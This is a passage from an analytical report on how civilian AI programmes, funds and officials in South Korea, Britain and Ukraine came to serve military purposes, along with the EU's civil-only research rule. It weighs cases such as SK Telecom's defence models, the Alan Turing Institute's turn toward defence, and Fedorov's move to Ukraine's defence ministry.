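It is harder to say how much of A.X K1 the state is responsible for, because SK Telecom rents out GPUs as a business and might have built a large model without the contest. The defence version is more clearly tied to public money because the state supplied chips specifically for it.

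### The eliminated teams

Naver Cloud and NC AI both turned to military customers after leaving the contest. Lee (2026), in *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*, reports that Naver Cloud set up a defence task force in June 2026, its first unit devoted only to military work. The company wants to use its own model, HyperCLOVA X, to combine military data from many sources and help commanders make decisions. It also plans to put small data centres on frontline bases and ships, where they would keep working if the network failed. Naver Cloud would send engineers to work alongside the troops, an approach Lee compares to that of the American defence company Palantir.

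In July Naver and Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI), an aircraft maker, agreed to develop a foundation model for the defence industry and an AI-based combat platform (최, 2026, *네이버·KAI, 방산 AI 파운데이션 모델 개발 협력...독자 기술로 '소버린' 구현*). NC AI and Hyundai Rotem won a project from the state's Agency for Defense Development to build a simulator and modular robots for the battlefield. NC AI is responsible for the "world model", which lets a robot predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions.

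When a state picks national champions by elimination, the losers keep their trained engineers and working models but lose access to the contest's GPUs. When journalists asked Ryu about help for Motif, he said a special scheme for one company would be inappropriate and that Motif could apply to other government programmes. The defence ministry is an obvious alternative customer. *네이버는 지휘통제, SKT는 특화 LLM···IT 기업의 '국방 AI' 출사표* (유, 2026) reports that the ministry's AI budget for 2027 is 361 billion won, about three times the value of the GPUs promised to the remaining teams for half a year. Security concerns also make it hard for the armed forces to use foreign AI, so Korean companies face less competition in defence than in the civilian market.

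Elimination can't be the whole explanation. KT, another telecom operator, led none of the teams but has also set up a defence task force, and SK Telecom was still in the contest when it signed its memorandum. The size of the budget and the lack of foreign competition probably matter more than elimination. Naver Cloud's military work is also weak evidence of transfer from the project, since the company left after the first round and is offering its own model.

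### Plans and deliveries

Naver Cloud gave more detail at a September 2026 seminar for the defence ministry and the armed forces, according to *왜 네이버가 국방에?* (최, 2026). The company said it would start with logistics, training and administration, where data already exist and results are easy to measure. One of its technical leaders also showed a simulation in which AI controlled a drone's route and manoeuvres. He said that tests with real aircraft were under way and seemed to be going well, but did not reveal the type of aircraft, who was testing it or the schedule.

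| Military use | Companies | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised A.X K1 for the defence ministry | SK Telecom | Delivered |
| Language model with further training on defence data | SK Telecom | In development |
| A.X K2 for the defence ministry | SK Telecom | Planned |
| Support for commanders' decisions | Naver Cloud | Proposed |
| Logistics, training and administration | Naver Cloud | Proposed |
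| Control of drones | Naver Cloud | Simulated; the company reports tests with real aircraft |
| Defence foundation model and combat platform | Naver and KAI | Agreed |
| Battlefield simulator and modular robots | NC AI and Hyundai Rotem | Research project |

Only the first row records a delivery, which does not establish that the armed forces have deployed the model. In its account of the delivery, SK Telecom names no unit that uses A.X K1 and no task that the model performs. In November, 이데일리's *내년 독파모 3차 모델 나오면 국방에 즉시 적용해야* (2026) reported a call for the armed forces to adapt the third-round model quickly so that soldiers could use it in their work. The call suggests that they did not yet rely on an earlier model.

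### Which limits apply

South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act), came into force on 22 January 2026 and does little to restrict military use. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and sets closer oversight for "high-impact" systems in fields such as healthcare and energy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Article 4 exempts AI developed and used exclusively for national defence or security, as designated by presidential decree, according to Chambers' *A new era for AI*. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption.

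The word "exclusively" should limit the exemption. Factories and consumers also use A.X K2, so the general model presumably remains under the Act, but a version made only for the defence ministry could be exempt. Even if the Act covered both versions, it would not stop the transfer, because its labelling and oversight rules govern how companies offer AI and do not restrict publicly funded models to civilian use.

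Civil-society groups objected to the exemption before SK Telecom signed anything. In February 2025, *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee et al., 2025) called the exemption controversial and criticised the Act for banning no AI systems. The report, written for the digital-rights group Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, is mainly about surveillance, privacy and the rights of people affected by AI. It objects to unregulated military AI more than to the use of civilian money for it.

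The science ministry awarded the defence model's GPUs to a military project, so they are clearly not restricted to civilian use. It is less clear whether the contest's GPUs come with any terms about military work.

The strictest rules protect military data. SK Telecom says that defence customers run its models on closed internal systems and that confidential data stay there. Naver Cloud proposes to build a "semi-finished" model outside the military network from public and unclassified data, then bring the model, tools and engineers inside to finish it with secret data. Such rules protect secrets but do not prevent the military from using civilian technology. They make civilian models harder to adapt, because developers without access to real military data have to use synthetic or foreign data, which can make a model less reliable in the field. They also favour Korean suppliers over foreign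 ones, which probably leads the military to use more technology from the civilian programme.

The defence ministry is trying to remove some of these obstacles. According to *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수* (강, 2026), the ministry published specifications in July 2026 for a 21.4 billion won platform that can train AI on data classified as military secrets. The ministry's partner was the National Information Society Agency, a public body that also ran one of the benchmarks in the science ministry's contest.

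*국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다* (오, 2026) reported in September that the defence ministry also plans a separate law on defence AI. In October the ministry began planning a data centre to pool the GPUs now scattered across the army, navy and air force, and it expects to finish the plan in the second half of 2027 (강, 2026, *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수*). With its own data centre, the ministry would need fewer of the science ministry's GPUs, but it would still need someone to build the models.

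## Britain's national AI institute and Sovereign AI fund

South Korea's government is passing a civilian model on to its armed forces, while Britain's has tried to change the purpose of the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI, and has used a general programme for AI companies to back defence firms. The institute is a charity at the British Library in London. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told it to make defence its priority and said that further government money depended on this.

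### The institute before the letter

David Cameron's government set up the institute in 2015 for data science, and it took on AI two years later. Its three main research areas were environmental sustainability, health and national security, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. The institute was mostly but never purely civilian. It already had research centres for defence AI and for cyber defence, and defence and security bodies funded some of its work.

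The institute is legally independent, but most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government, as Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reports. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, had also awarded it £100 million over five years.

The Alan Turing Institute was in trouble well before Kyle wrote. In a review published by EPSRC (2024), an independent panel found "strong evidence" of high-quality research with real impact. The panel also thought the institute's governance was holding it back, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). At the end of 2024, 93 staff signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said the institute would take forward only 22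 of its 104 projects.

### What Kyle asked for

Kyle wanted the institute to put defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" first, and to have executives with a relevant background. Work outside defence "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but justified the change by arguing that its "current reliance on public funding" made value for money imperative (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). He said it should keep the funding it needed for its reforms, but that the government might review the longer-term arrangement in 2026, about two years into a five-year award.

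In this case, civilian AI feeds military capability when a minister redirects an existing organisation, along with its researchers, partnerships and reputation. This can cost the defence budget little. Kyle promised only to maintain research funding from defence and national security for three years. If defence research grows while that funding stays level, other funders have to pay for the growth, most obviously through the core science grant.

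Kyle also promised to place more defence and security staff inside the institute and to supply it with new research problems. Those staff would be a second channel, because they could learn the institute's methods and take them back to their departments.

The change may also have had an accounting reason. Britain had just committed itself to NATO's target of spending 5% of national income on defence and security by 2035, of which up to 1.5% can go on security in a broad sense. When the BBC asked whether the institute's funding would count, Downing Street did not explicitly confirm that it would, but said the 1.5% would include "investments that raise the overall resilience of our society". If the funding does count, part of the change could be relabelling research that would have happened anyway.

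### Seventy-eight projects

In August 2025 the institute's chief executive, Jean Innes, and its chair, Doug Gurr, agreed to "step up" its defence work. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that they also promised to continue environment and healthcare work where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders. Gurr wrote separately that defence should not be the "sole focus", according to Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push*.

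Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, and Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in a reshuffle the same month. In October the institute launched a new research programme. *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (Claridge, 2025) lists its main subjects as defence, national security, health and the environment, so some civilian work continued. The board asked Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, how the institute could best support the government's aims for AI in defence and intelligence.

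By then the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. Girolami had announced in April that 82 projects would not go forward, three months before Kyle wrote the letter to which Computer Weekly attributes the transformation. The letter is therefore unlikely to explain most of the cuts, though it probably had more influence on what replaced them. Some of the 78 projects had finished or moved elsewhere, so less civilian research was lost than the figure suggests.

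The first new mission was to develop tools that protect energy, transport and utilities from cyber attacks. This counts as national security work, but it would mainly benefit the public who use these services. A researcher who moves to it from a health project would not be developing weapons.

### The staff complaint and the trustees

The restructuring put about 50 of the institute's more than 400 employees at risk of redundancy. Staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. Their complaint, made anonymously "due to a well-founded fear of retaliation", accused the leadership of misusing public funds and failing to deliver the institute's mission, according to Capital Business' *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* (2025). The institute replied that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint had found no concerns.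 Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025) reports that the Commission had opened a compliance case by early September. The new programme went ahead the following month.

Charity law is a serious safeguard in principle. Trustees must pursue their charity's own purposes and use their own judgement, so a minister cannot simply give them orders. But they can accept conditional funding if the work fits those purposes, as AI research for the navy does. The law therefore allowed the trustees to refuse such funding, but did not provide income to replace it.

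Gurr's objection to a sole focus on defence is the best evidence that the trustees limited anything, though even that limit may have depended on money from outside the government. According to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025), Gurr and other leaders reportedly told staff in September that health and environment work might continue with non-government funding, but later said that the institute had to focus on the government's priorities.

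Legal independence had a clearer effect on oversight. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the institute's funder and the public body to which EPSRC belongs, received the earlier complaint about the institute's management but passed it to the institute's own whistleblowing team. UKRI did not investigate directly, on the grounds that the institute was a separate legal entity. That independence did not stop a minister from rewriting the institute's priorities.

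### Was the change justified?

The government argues that the military needs AI and that the institute had spread itself too thinly. Its 2025 defence review called a shift towards autonomy and AI "an immediate priority" and gave AI that listens for Russian submarines as one example. Lord Vallance, a science minister, told the House of Lords in September 2025 that the institute had made progress but still had to move from a broad portfolio to a more focused model, according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025).

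A better argument than either comes from the institute's own description of its role, which is to do research that companies and individual universities can't or won't do. Secret defence work fits that description well because few universities have the cleared staff and secure rooms to work on a submarine's recordings, whereas a university can study hospital scans without a national institute.

Louis Mosley, the head of Palantir UK, also supported the government, saying Britain was in an AI arms race and had to put all its resources into staying ahead. His company supplies data software to the British armed forces, so he is not a neutral source.

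Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who co-chairs a parliamentary group on AI, objects to using defence research as "cover for broader institutional failure", though not to the research itself. He also wants a national body that can give the government "dispassionate advice" on the ethics of AI. A member of staff told Times Higher Education that a single focus was too narrow for a technology with so many uses.

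Clement-Jones seems right about the first point. The 2024 panel criticised how the institute was run but praised its research, and it is hard to see how switching from hospital scans to submarines would improve its management. But his complaint that defence would be "virtually the exclusive domain" of the institute was premature, given the programme the institute launched a month later.

His worry about advice deserved more attention. Managers allegedly told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. The institute had recently been doing more work on responsible AI and ethics. If that work is cut first, the country will lose some of the people best placed to criticise military AI just as it spends more on it. The department replied that the institute relies heavily on public money, so it is fair for the government to have "some kind of input". That is reasonable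 for most research, but less reasonable when the researchers' job includes telling the government it is wrong.

### The 2026 review and the September plan

In April 2026 UKRI published a midterm review that went further than the 2024 panel. According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the review found scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also called for the institute to reinstate external scientific advice and scrutiny, which means an ordinary check on the choice of research had lapsed during the upheaval.

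UKRI describes the review as independent, but it came nine months after a minister had set the direction, and the body that produced it depends on the minister's department for its budget. The review is better evidence that the institute had problems than that defence was the solution.

Gurr left around the same time to chair the competition regulator, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. The incoming chief executive had until September to produce a plan, and UKRI would then have it independently assessed. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress". This may be the promised assessment, since the timing fits, although the article describes it as a midterm review. Better value for money doesn't show how much civilian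 research survived.

In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute's job advert *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* listed the institute's main areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. It did not list health, one of the three original areas. The omission is consistent with the critics' fears, but one advert is weak evidence that health research has ended. Environmental work may have lasted better because forecasting floods and storms can count as national resilience.

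The job pays £96,000 to £115,000 a year and involves leading a team that trains, adapts and shrinks language models, including for low-powered computers. The team will work across the institute's programmes, including defence and environmental forecasting, and in classified settings where necessary. So even where a civilian mission survives, the team can use methods developed for it in defence work.

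The evidence for a change of direction is good, but it does not yet show that the armed forces have received anything they would otherwise have lacked. Nobody has publicly traced a military system to the work that followed Kyle's letter.

### Buying a share of Agon

While the institute was changing course, the government was putting money directly into AI companies through its Sovereign AI programme. The Cabinet Office says the programme aims to help promising British firms develop technology, win government contracts and grow in Britain. It includes a fund that buys shares and a scheme that buys research and development.

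On 23 November 2026 the fund invested in Agon, a London company that builds a "virtual battlefield" for training and testing military AI. Much of this testing now happens outdoors with real equipment, which is slow and expensive. A simulator could let developers check at lower cost whether a system still works against a swarm of drones or when an enemy has cut its communications. Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, founded Agon with Junaid Hussain, who had already co-founded another defence firm.

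The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) describes the two funds' first joint investment, in a $70 million round that valued Agon at $450 million. The National Security Strategic Investment Fund backs dual-use technology that could strengthen national security. The announcement gives no figure for the state's contribution. If the valuation includes the new money, the round's investors together bought about 16% of the company. The state's share must be smaller, since private investors also took part.

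The Sovereign AI fund, a general AI programme, supports military capability by taking equity in Agon, a defence company. Unlike in the Turing Institute's case, only money passes from the programme to military work. Agon designs its product for war, so there is no civilian technology to convert and no conversion cost. The investment also leaves the armed forces further from getting a product than a contract would, because it entitles the fund only to a share of the company.

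Agon probably didn't need the state's money. It had already raised $30 million, and its backers include the venture capital firms Northzone and Lux Capital. Constant called the joint investment "a strong endorsement", which may matter more to him than the money because it could reassure cautious military buyers. He wants to build the technology "in Europe, for Europe", which suggests that it won't benefit only British forces.

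Britain screens investments in sensitive companies under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Anyone taking more than a quarter of a company in fields such as AI and defence must notify the government first, and ministers can block the deal. The Act is meant to keep companies like Agon from buyers who pose a security risk. The state was one of the buyers in the Agon deal, and the Act was never meant to stop public money for AI from reaching a defence firm.

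More such deals are likely. The latest Budget gave the fund another £140 million and a new focus on "Physical and Industrial AI", a field where factory and military robots can have a lot in common.

### The first two contracts

On 2 December 2026 the government announced the first awards from Sovereign AI's £180 million procurement scheme. Under the scheme, the state acts as an early customer by setting a problem and paying a small or medium-sized company to solve it and test the result in real conditions. The company does the work in Britain and keeps the intellectual property.

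| | Arondite | Doubleword |
|---|---|---|
| Value | £3.1 million | £2 million |
| Share of the scheme | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Customer | Ministry of Defence | Government in general |
| Work | Software that lets military systems switch between AI models | Access to open-weight models on British infrastructure, with a target of halving the cost of each unit of output |
| Earlier work | Cobalt, a system for coordinating missions | Tripled the efficiency of running models on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer |

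Together the contracts use less than 3% of the scheme's money, so they are weak evidence of how the rest will be divided between civilian and military work. Arondite received about 61% of the amount awarded so far, but one more civilian contract the size of Doubleword's would give civilian work the larger share. The entire scheme would equal only about 0.06% of the £298 billion Britain plans to spend on its armed forces over the next four years.

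Arondite's contract is the clearest case in Britain of general AI funding paying for something soldiers will use. The new software will extend Cobalt, which the Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade already run. But Arondite's existing military ties weaken any claim that the software depended on the scheme. The company had recently won a navy contract worth several million pounds and had tripled its staff to 80 during the year. The Ministry of Defence could presumably have found another £3.1 million for a supplier it knew.

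Ministers see equipping the armed forces and helping British business as compatible aims. John Healey, the chancellor and a former defence secretary, said that every pound invested in defence "must work twice" by doing both.

Researchers from University College London and Oxford founded Doubleword in 2021. Its 18-month contract is mainly intended to make AI cheaper for the state to run. The contract looks civilian, but the state includes the Ministry of Defence, which could use cheaper models for its paperwork or intelligence reports. Because Doubleword keeps its intellectual property, it can later sell what it develops to defence companies. Under the same term, Arondite could offer its defence software to civilian customers or, subject to export rules, to foreign armies. Arondite plans to open an office in Oslo.

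The Ministry of Defence published principles for the ethical use of AI in 2022 and added more detailed internal rules in 2024. They cover how the armed forces develop and use AI, and could well affect how Arondite's software behaves in the field, but they do not cover which budget paid for it. The announcements of the Agon investment and the procurement awards contain an identical sentence about adopting defence AI "ethically, responsibly and rapidly", which states an aspiration but sets no test that a company could fail.

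Arondite's software could weaken AI suppliers' usage policies. A supplier's threat to withdraw its model is most effective when replacing the model would mean rebuilding everything around it, and Arondite is being paid to make replacement easy. This is a sensible precaution for the Ministry of Defence against depending on one supplier, but it leaves each supplier with less power to enforce its policy.

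## Ukraine's digital ministry and the war

In Ukraine, officials moved into defence, whereas British ministers mostly redirected institutions and money towards it. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had spent more than six years putting public services on Ukrainians' phones, became defence minister on 14 January 2026. Several colleagues who had helped him build the app for those services also took senior posts at the ministry. This is the clearest recent case of transfer through people, because the officials held public posts and their careers are easy to follow.

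### Diia

Ukraine's government set up the Ministry of Digital Transformation in August 2019, with Fedorov as its first minister. He had run a digital marketing agency and then the online side of Volodymyr Zelensky's presidential campaign. The ministry's best-known product is Diia, an app and website where citizens can show a passport or driving licence, pay taxes and register a business, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's most effective defense minister?* (2026). The Record's *Ukraine appoints digital chief as defense minister to drive military reform* reports that about 23 million Ukrainians use the app, but gives no source for the figure.

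Diia, a programme of digital public services, had little to do with AI at first. But the people who built it learned to simplify paperwork, release software quickly and persuade agencies to share records. An AI adoption programme would teach its staff much the same skills.

### From passports to drones

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the digital ministry took on military work alongside Diia. Fedorov negotiated with Elon Musk to supply Ukrainian forces with Starlink satellite internet. The same year, he launched the Army of Drones with the General Staff and UNITED24, the government's fundraising platform. The programme buys and repairs drones and trains their operators.

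Brave1, a platform shared with the defence ministry, followed in 2023. It brings companies and investors together to develop military technology. Military units can use its online marketplace to compare drones and other equipment and order them from the makers. They can pay with points earned for strikes confirmed on video, so successful units get more equipment and some choice over what they get. The marketplace is more like a consumer website than a traditional arms purchase, in which headquarters decides what everyone will use.

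When Fedorov asked parliament for the defence job, he said he was coming not as the creator of Diia but as someone whose team had worked on the war since 2022, RBC-Ukraine reported. That description is fair, because by 2026 the digital ministry was already partly a defence organisation, and much of the transfer to military use had taken place before anyone changed jobs.

### Who moved

| | At the digital ministry | Other experience | At the defence ministry |
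|---|---|---|---|
| Mykhailo Fedorov | Minister from 2019 | Digital marketing | Minister, January to July 2026 |
| Oleksii Vyskub | First deputy minister, responsible for developing Diia | Worked on the ministry's military projects from 2022 | First deputy minister |
| Mstyslav Banik | Led Diia's launch | Enlisted in 2024 and helped develop drone units in an assault brigade | Digital products from 2025, then deputy minister for procurement reform |
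| Yurii Myronenko | Deputy minister | Headed the state communications security service; lieutenant colonel | Deputy minister for innovation, then inspector general |

Banik and Myronenko were already at the defence ministry when Fedorov arrived. His appointment gave them more power and brought in Vyskub. These details come from UNN's *Deputy composition updated in the Ministry of Defense* and Kyiv Independent's *Defense Minister Fedorov announces appointments for new deputy, inspector general* (2026).

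Fedorov also made room for them. The government dismissed five deputy defence ministers in January and Lieutenant General Yevhen Moisiuk in May, according to *Ukraine's Cabinet Dismisses Two Deputy Defense Ministers* (2026) by NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group. NAKO noted in *No military officers left in the leadership of the Ministry of Defence?* that the ministry's top leadership was by then entirely civilian.

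The ministry also announced an "IT vertical" for the armed forces in early 2026, with new roles for specialists in digital transformation. In Ukrainian official usage, a "vertical" is a chain of posts from headquarters down through the ranks. These posts could matter more than a minister's appointment because they would keep technologists in the army after the minister left. The announcement doesn't show how many of the posts the armed forces have filled.

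Some Ukrainians thought Fedorov was more useful in his previous post. Oleksandr Hara, of the Center for Defense Strategies in Kyiv, told Rzheutska that many of the arms makers' problems, such as limits on exports, lay outside the defence ministry's powers (*Ukraine's new defense minister Fedorov eyes army tech reform*, 2026). The move also hurt the civilian digital ministry, which lost its minister and his first deputy within weeks of each other. Another deputy, Oleksandr Borniakov, took over temporarily.

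### Six months at the ministry

Fedorov's most important reform changed who decides what the army buys. Previously, the General Staff identified the equipment the forces needed and a procurement agency bought it by tender. According to *Zelensky vs Fedorov* (Nieczypor, 2026), some companies used informal contacts with the General Staff to sell overpriced or substandard products. Since March 2026, the General Staff has set only the technical specifications for drones, without naming a model or maker. The choice of model then depends on combat performance recorded in a digital system called Mission Control.

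This makes favouritism harder, but a new drone has no combat record, and a model that units use against easy targets will look better than it is. Fedorov wanted to judge whole military operations by such data too. His critics said this left the assessment of combat to algorithms that did not account for battlefield conditions.

Zelensky announced on 15 July that Fedorov would not be in the next government. Meduza's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov stopped rubber-stamping the General Staff's requests* (2026) summarises the president's reasons, as lawmakers who met him described them to Ukrainian journalists. Fedorov and the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, had different views of the war, and Fedorov paid for a different category of weapon from the one the generals requested. He had also failed to deliver a promised reform of mobilisation. One participant recalled Zelensky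 saying, "Misha wants to digitize everything."

Fedorov answered the next day that Syrskyi had begun blocking everything the ministry proposed. He said that the draft offices he was meant to reform belonged to the Ground Forces, under the General Staff, and that he had asked Zelensky to replace Syrskyi. Syrskyi responded by urging unity, according to *Syrsky Breaks Silence After Fedorov's Attack* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

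Outside analysts mostly suggested other motives. Nieczypor thinks the main one was to stop the procurement reform, which threatened well-connected companies. *Consolidating presidential power* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, emphasises Zelensky's wish to remove a popular rival before future elections. Both are inferences, and sources disagree about the polling behind the second. Nieczypor says that Fedorov had overtaken the president in public trust, but Chatham House's *How the dismissal of Ukraine's popular defence minister backfired for Zelenskyy* (2026) gives Fedorov 50% and Zelensky 61–62%, citing the same polling institute.

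Zelensky reportedly told the lawmakers that he would ideally replace both men. Within a week, after protests in Kyiv and other cities, he had also replaced Syrskyi with a general seen as Fedorov's ally. This fits his account that the two men could not work together, though the protests probably forced the second dismissal. The quarrel was partly about the civilian team's methods. The generals tolerated a digital ministry that supplied extra drones, but once the same people controlled the main budget, their methods took decisions away from the General Staff.

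### What happened to the team

Zelensky seems to have wanted Fedorov's skills but not to have him run the defence ministry. Fedorov turned down an offer to become deputy prime minister for military innovation and said he would return only as defence minister (Chiu and Zakharchenko, 2026, *Thanks No Thanks*). On 19 August parliament gave that post to Yevhenii Khmara, a security service officer who had overseen long-range drone strikes on Russia (Powers, 2026, *Parliament votes through Yevhen Khmara to succeed Fedorov as defense minister*).

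On the day of the vote, Channel 24's *Частина команди Федорова може піти з Міноборони після призначення Хмари* (2026) relayed a report that some members of Fedorov's team planned to leave the Defence Ministry, probably for his next projects. One of them said that Khmara had nobody to put in the top jobs. Banik stayed to continue the procurement reform, according to TSN's *Заступник Федорова залишився на посаді* (2026).

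Khmara said he was keeping the existing team, but he also turned to people from outside Fedorov's team. In August he planned to bring back Anna Hvozdiar, one of the five deputies dismissed in January, to oversee the defence industry and exports (Channel 24, *Перестановки в Минобороны*, 2026). In November Moisiuk returned as a deputy minister and Valerii Poida took charge of defence innovation, according to UNN's *Министр обороны Хмара получил двух заместителей* (2026).

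As far as appointments and speeches show, the reforms have fared better than the protesters feared. Khmara promised parliament that weapons would be bought "through transparent procedures and without unnecessary bureaucracy", according to *312 votes in favor*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. A day after the dismissal, Nieczypor predicted that Ukraine would use drones less, which seems unlikely under a minister who made his name with them. It is less certain that the ministry will extend performance-based buying from drones to other weapons, as Fedorov intended. Fedorov also left his changes to mobilisation unfinished, having announced fixed-term contracts and higher infantry pay only in June.

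Fedorov may take some of the knowledge abroad. Italy's defence minister asked him to advise on defence innovation, based on Ukraine's experience. Ukraine has no obvious reason to object, since Italy supports it. But *Fedorov decries corruption in Defense Ministry, doubles down on calls for elections* (Basmat, 2026) reports that he also told an interviewer that "hundreds of extremely talented people" were tying their futures to projects he would launch. A state that gains a capability by moving people can lose it when they leave. Kalam, by contrast, brought a rocket stage with him when he moved from India's space agency to its missile laboratory, and the laboratory would have kept it if he had left.

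### What the civilian programme supplied

The digital ministry supplied its working methods and managers who already knew one another and could run a large software project. Army+, the defence ministry's app for soldiers, and Reserve+, its app for people liable to serve, closely follow Diia, and Banik worked on both. Open tenders and digital tracking of contracts extend the team's approach to permits and licences to weapons procurement.

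Technology companies' trust in Fedorov also mattered, though its value is harder to measure. He had known Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, since his years as digital minister. In February 2026 he persuaded Musk to cut off Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using without permission. Ukrainian brigade commanders told the Kyiv Independent that this helped their counterattacks in the south-east. Schmidt's company makes the Hornet, the main drone in the campaign against Russian supply routes. Fedorov launched that campaign in May with 5 billion hryvnias ($112 million).

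In both examples, much also came from outside the ministry. Starlink and the Hornet are foreign products, and the European Union had recently allocated tens of billions of euros for Ukraine's defence. The war created the demand, tested every product within weeks and made officials accept risks they would have refused in peacetime. Some of the expertise was also military. Banik learned about drones in an assault brigade, and DELTA, the army's main battlefield software, began with a group of military volunteers several years before Diia existed. Ukraine would certainly have bought drones without a digital ministry. The civilian team probably helped it choose and buy them faster, though nobody has measured by how much.

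The published results are inconclusive. By July, Ukraine's air defences were regularly stopping more than 90% of incoming drones and cruise missiles, according to the Kyiv Independent, which credits Fedorov's reforms, including a review after each big attack. The newspaper doesn't say who measured the figure, which excludes ballistic missiles. An estimate that Ukrainian drones crippled or sank more than 50 merchant ships supplying Crimea also has no named source. Mission Control records how individual drones perform, but its data come from the armed forces that use them, and units have a reason to report success when points or supplies depend on it. The only independently measured figure here is for Fedorov's popularity. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology found that trust in him rose from 38% to 50% in six months.

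### Citizens' data and the draft

Ukraine has almost no limits on this movement of people, and its government doesn't want any. ArmyInform's *Yevhenii Khmara Appointed Minister of Defence of Ukraine* (2026) reports that Khmara, a major general, left military service before the vote because the law requires the defence minister to be a civilian. But that rule exists to keep the army under civilian control and, if anything, favours bringing in someone like Fedorov.

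Citizens' data are a more serious concern, because men of military age might stop using Diia if they thought it would help draft officers find them. Officials have kept Diia outwardly separate from conscription. The app displays records from other state registers and, according to the digital ministry, does not store them. The defence ministry keeps conscription records in a separate register, Oberih, and people check or update their entries through Reserve+. As digital minister, Fedorov said repeatedly that Diia would not deliver draft summonses.

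Ukraine keeps military summonses out of Diia, its app for government services, but the armed forces can obtain much of the data they need without the app. A law that Zelensky signed in April 2024 lets Oberih, the register of people liable for military service, receive data from civilian state registers. Ukraine's data protection law also allows exceptions for national security. Keeping summonses out of Diia therefore does more to protect confidence in the app than to protect the data.

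Diia has also supported the war effort directly. From March 2022, Ukrainians could report Russian troop movements through a chatbot that confirmed their identity through Diia. Reporting was voluntary, which makes it very different from passing tax records to a draft office. Still, lawyers have debated whether civilians who send such reports could lose their protection under the laws of war.

The draft offices' reputation makes the promise about summonses more important. Ukraine's ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, received 6,127 complaints about draft officers' conduct in 2025 and more than 3,000 in 2026 before Fedorov's dismissal. He thought the true number of violations could be three times as high. The complaints are about issues such as excessive force and unlawful detention rather than data, but they help explain why people would object to a link with Diia.

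Fedorov, who had made that promise, then became head of the defence ministry, which owns the conscription register. Hara had argued that digital reform of the ministry also needed civilian oversight, perhaps by an inspectorate answerable to parliament. Fedorov appointed an inspector general, but he put the post inside the ministry and gave it to Myronenko, his former deputy.

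## Research funds and universities limited to civilian work

Ukraine's government wanted its technologists to move into defence and placed almost no restrictions on them, but some research funders and universities have adopted civil clauses, which limit them to civilian work. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, is probably the largest fund with such a rule. It has more than €90 billion to spend between 2021 and 2027 on AI research, as well as work on cancer, batteries and much else. Article 7 of its founding regulation requires the research it funds to have an "exclusive focus on civil applications".

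The EU also pays for military research, but through a separate fund, the European Defence Fund. The EU's civil clause keeps the two budgets apart without implying that military research is wrong, whereas the older German and Japanese clauses do express that moral objection.

### What Horizon Europe's rule forbids

Applicants declare in the application form that their proposal has an exclusively civilian focus. Ethics reviewers then check the proposals shortlisted for funding for problems, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand changes or refuse the grant.

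The civilian-only rule applies to the aim of the research. A project may develop technology that armies could also use, and a defence company may take part, provided the work itself has a civilian purpose. For example, a team could train a model to find flood survivors in drone footage, but not to find soldiers. If an arms maker later adapts the published model to find soldiers, nobody has broken the rule, because it covers only the work the grant pays for.

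The rule would be hard to extend to later uses. Horizon Europe expects researchers to publish openly and encourages companies to use the results, and a funder can't control everyone who reads published work. The civil clause can still keep defence ministries from setting the research questions. It also stops researchers from using the grant to fit a technology to a weapon, so an army that wants the flood model has to pay for the conversion itself.

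Enforcement depends heavily on how applicants describe their work. A proposal for drone navigation may read the same whether it is intended for farmers or an army, and an applicant with a military customer has good reason to leave that out.

### The proposal to suspend Israeli start-ups

Israel is not in the EU but takes part in Horizon Europe as an associated member. In July 2025, after a review of Israel's human-rights obligations during the war in Gaza, the Commission proposed suspending Israel's participation in the Accelerator run by the European Innovation Council (EIC), the arm of Horizon Europe that gives grants to start-ups and buys shares in them. The Commission chose the Accelerator because its companies work on technologies with possible military uses, such as drones, cybersecurity and AI. Israeli universities could still have taken part in joint research projects.

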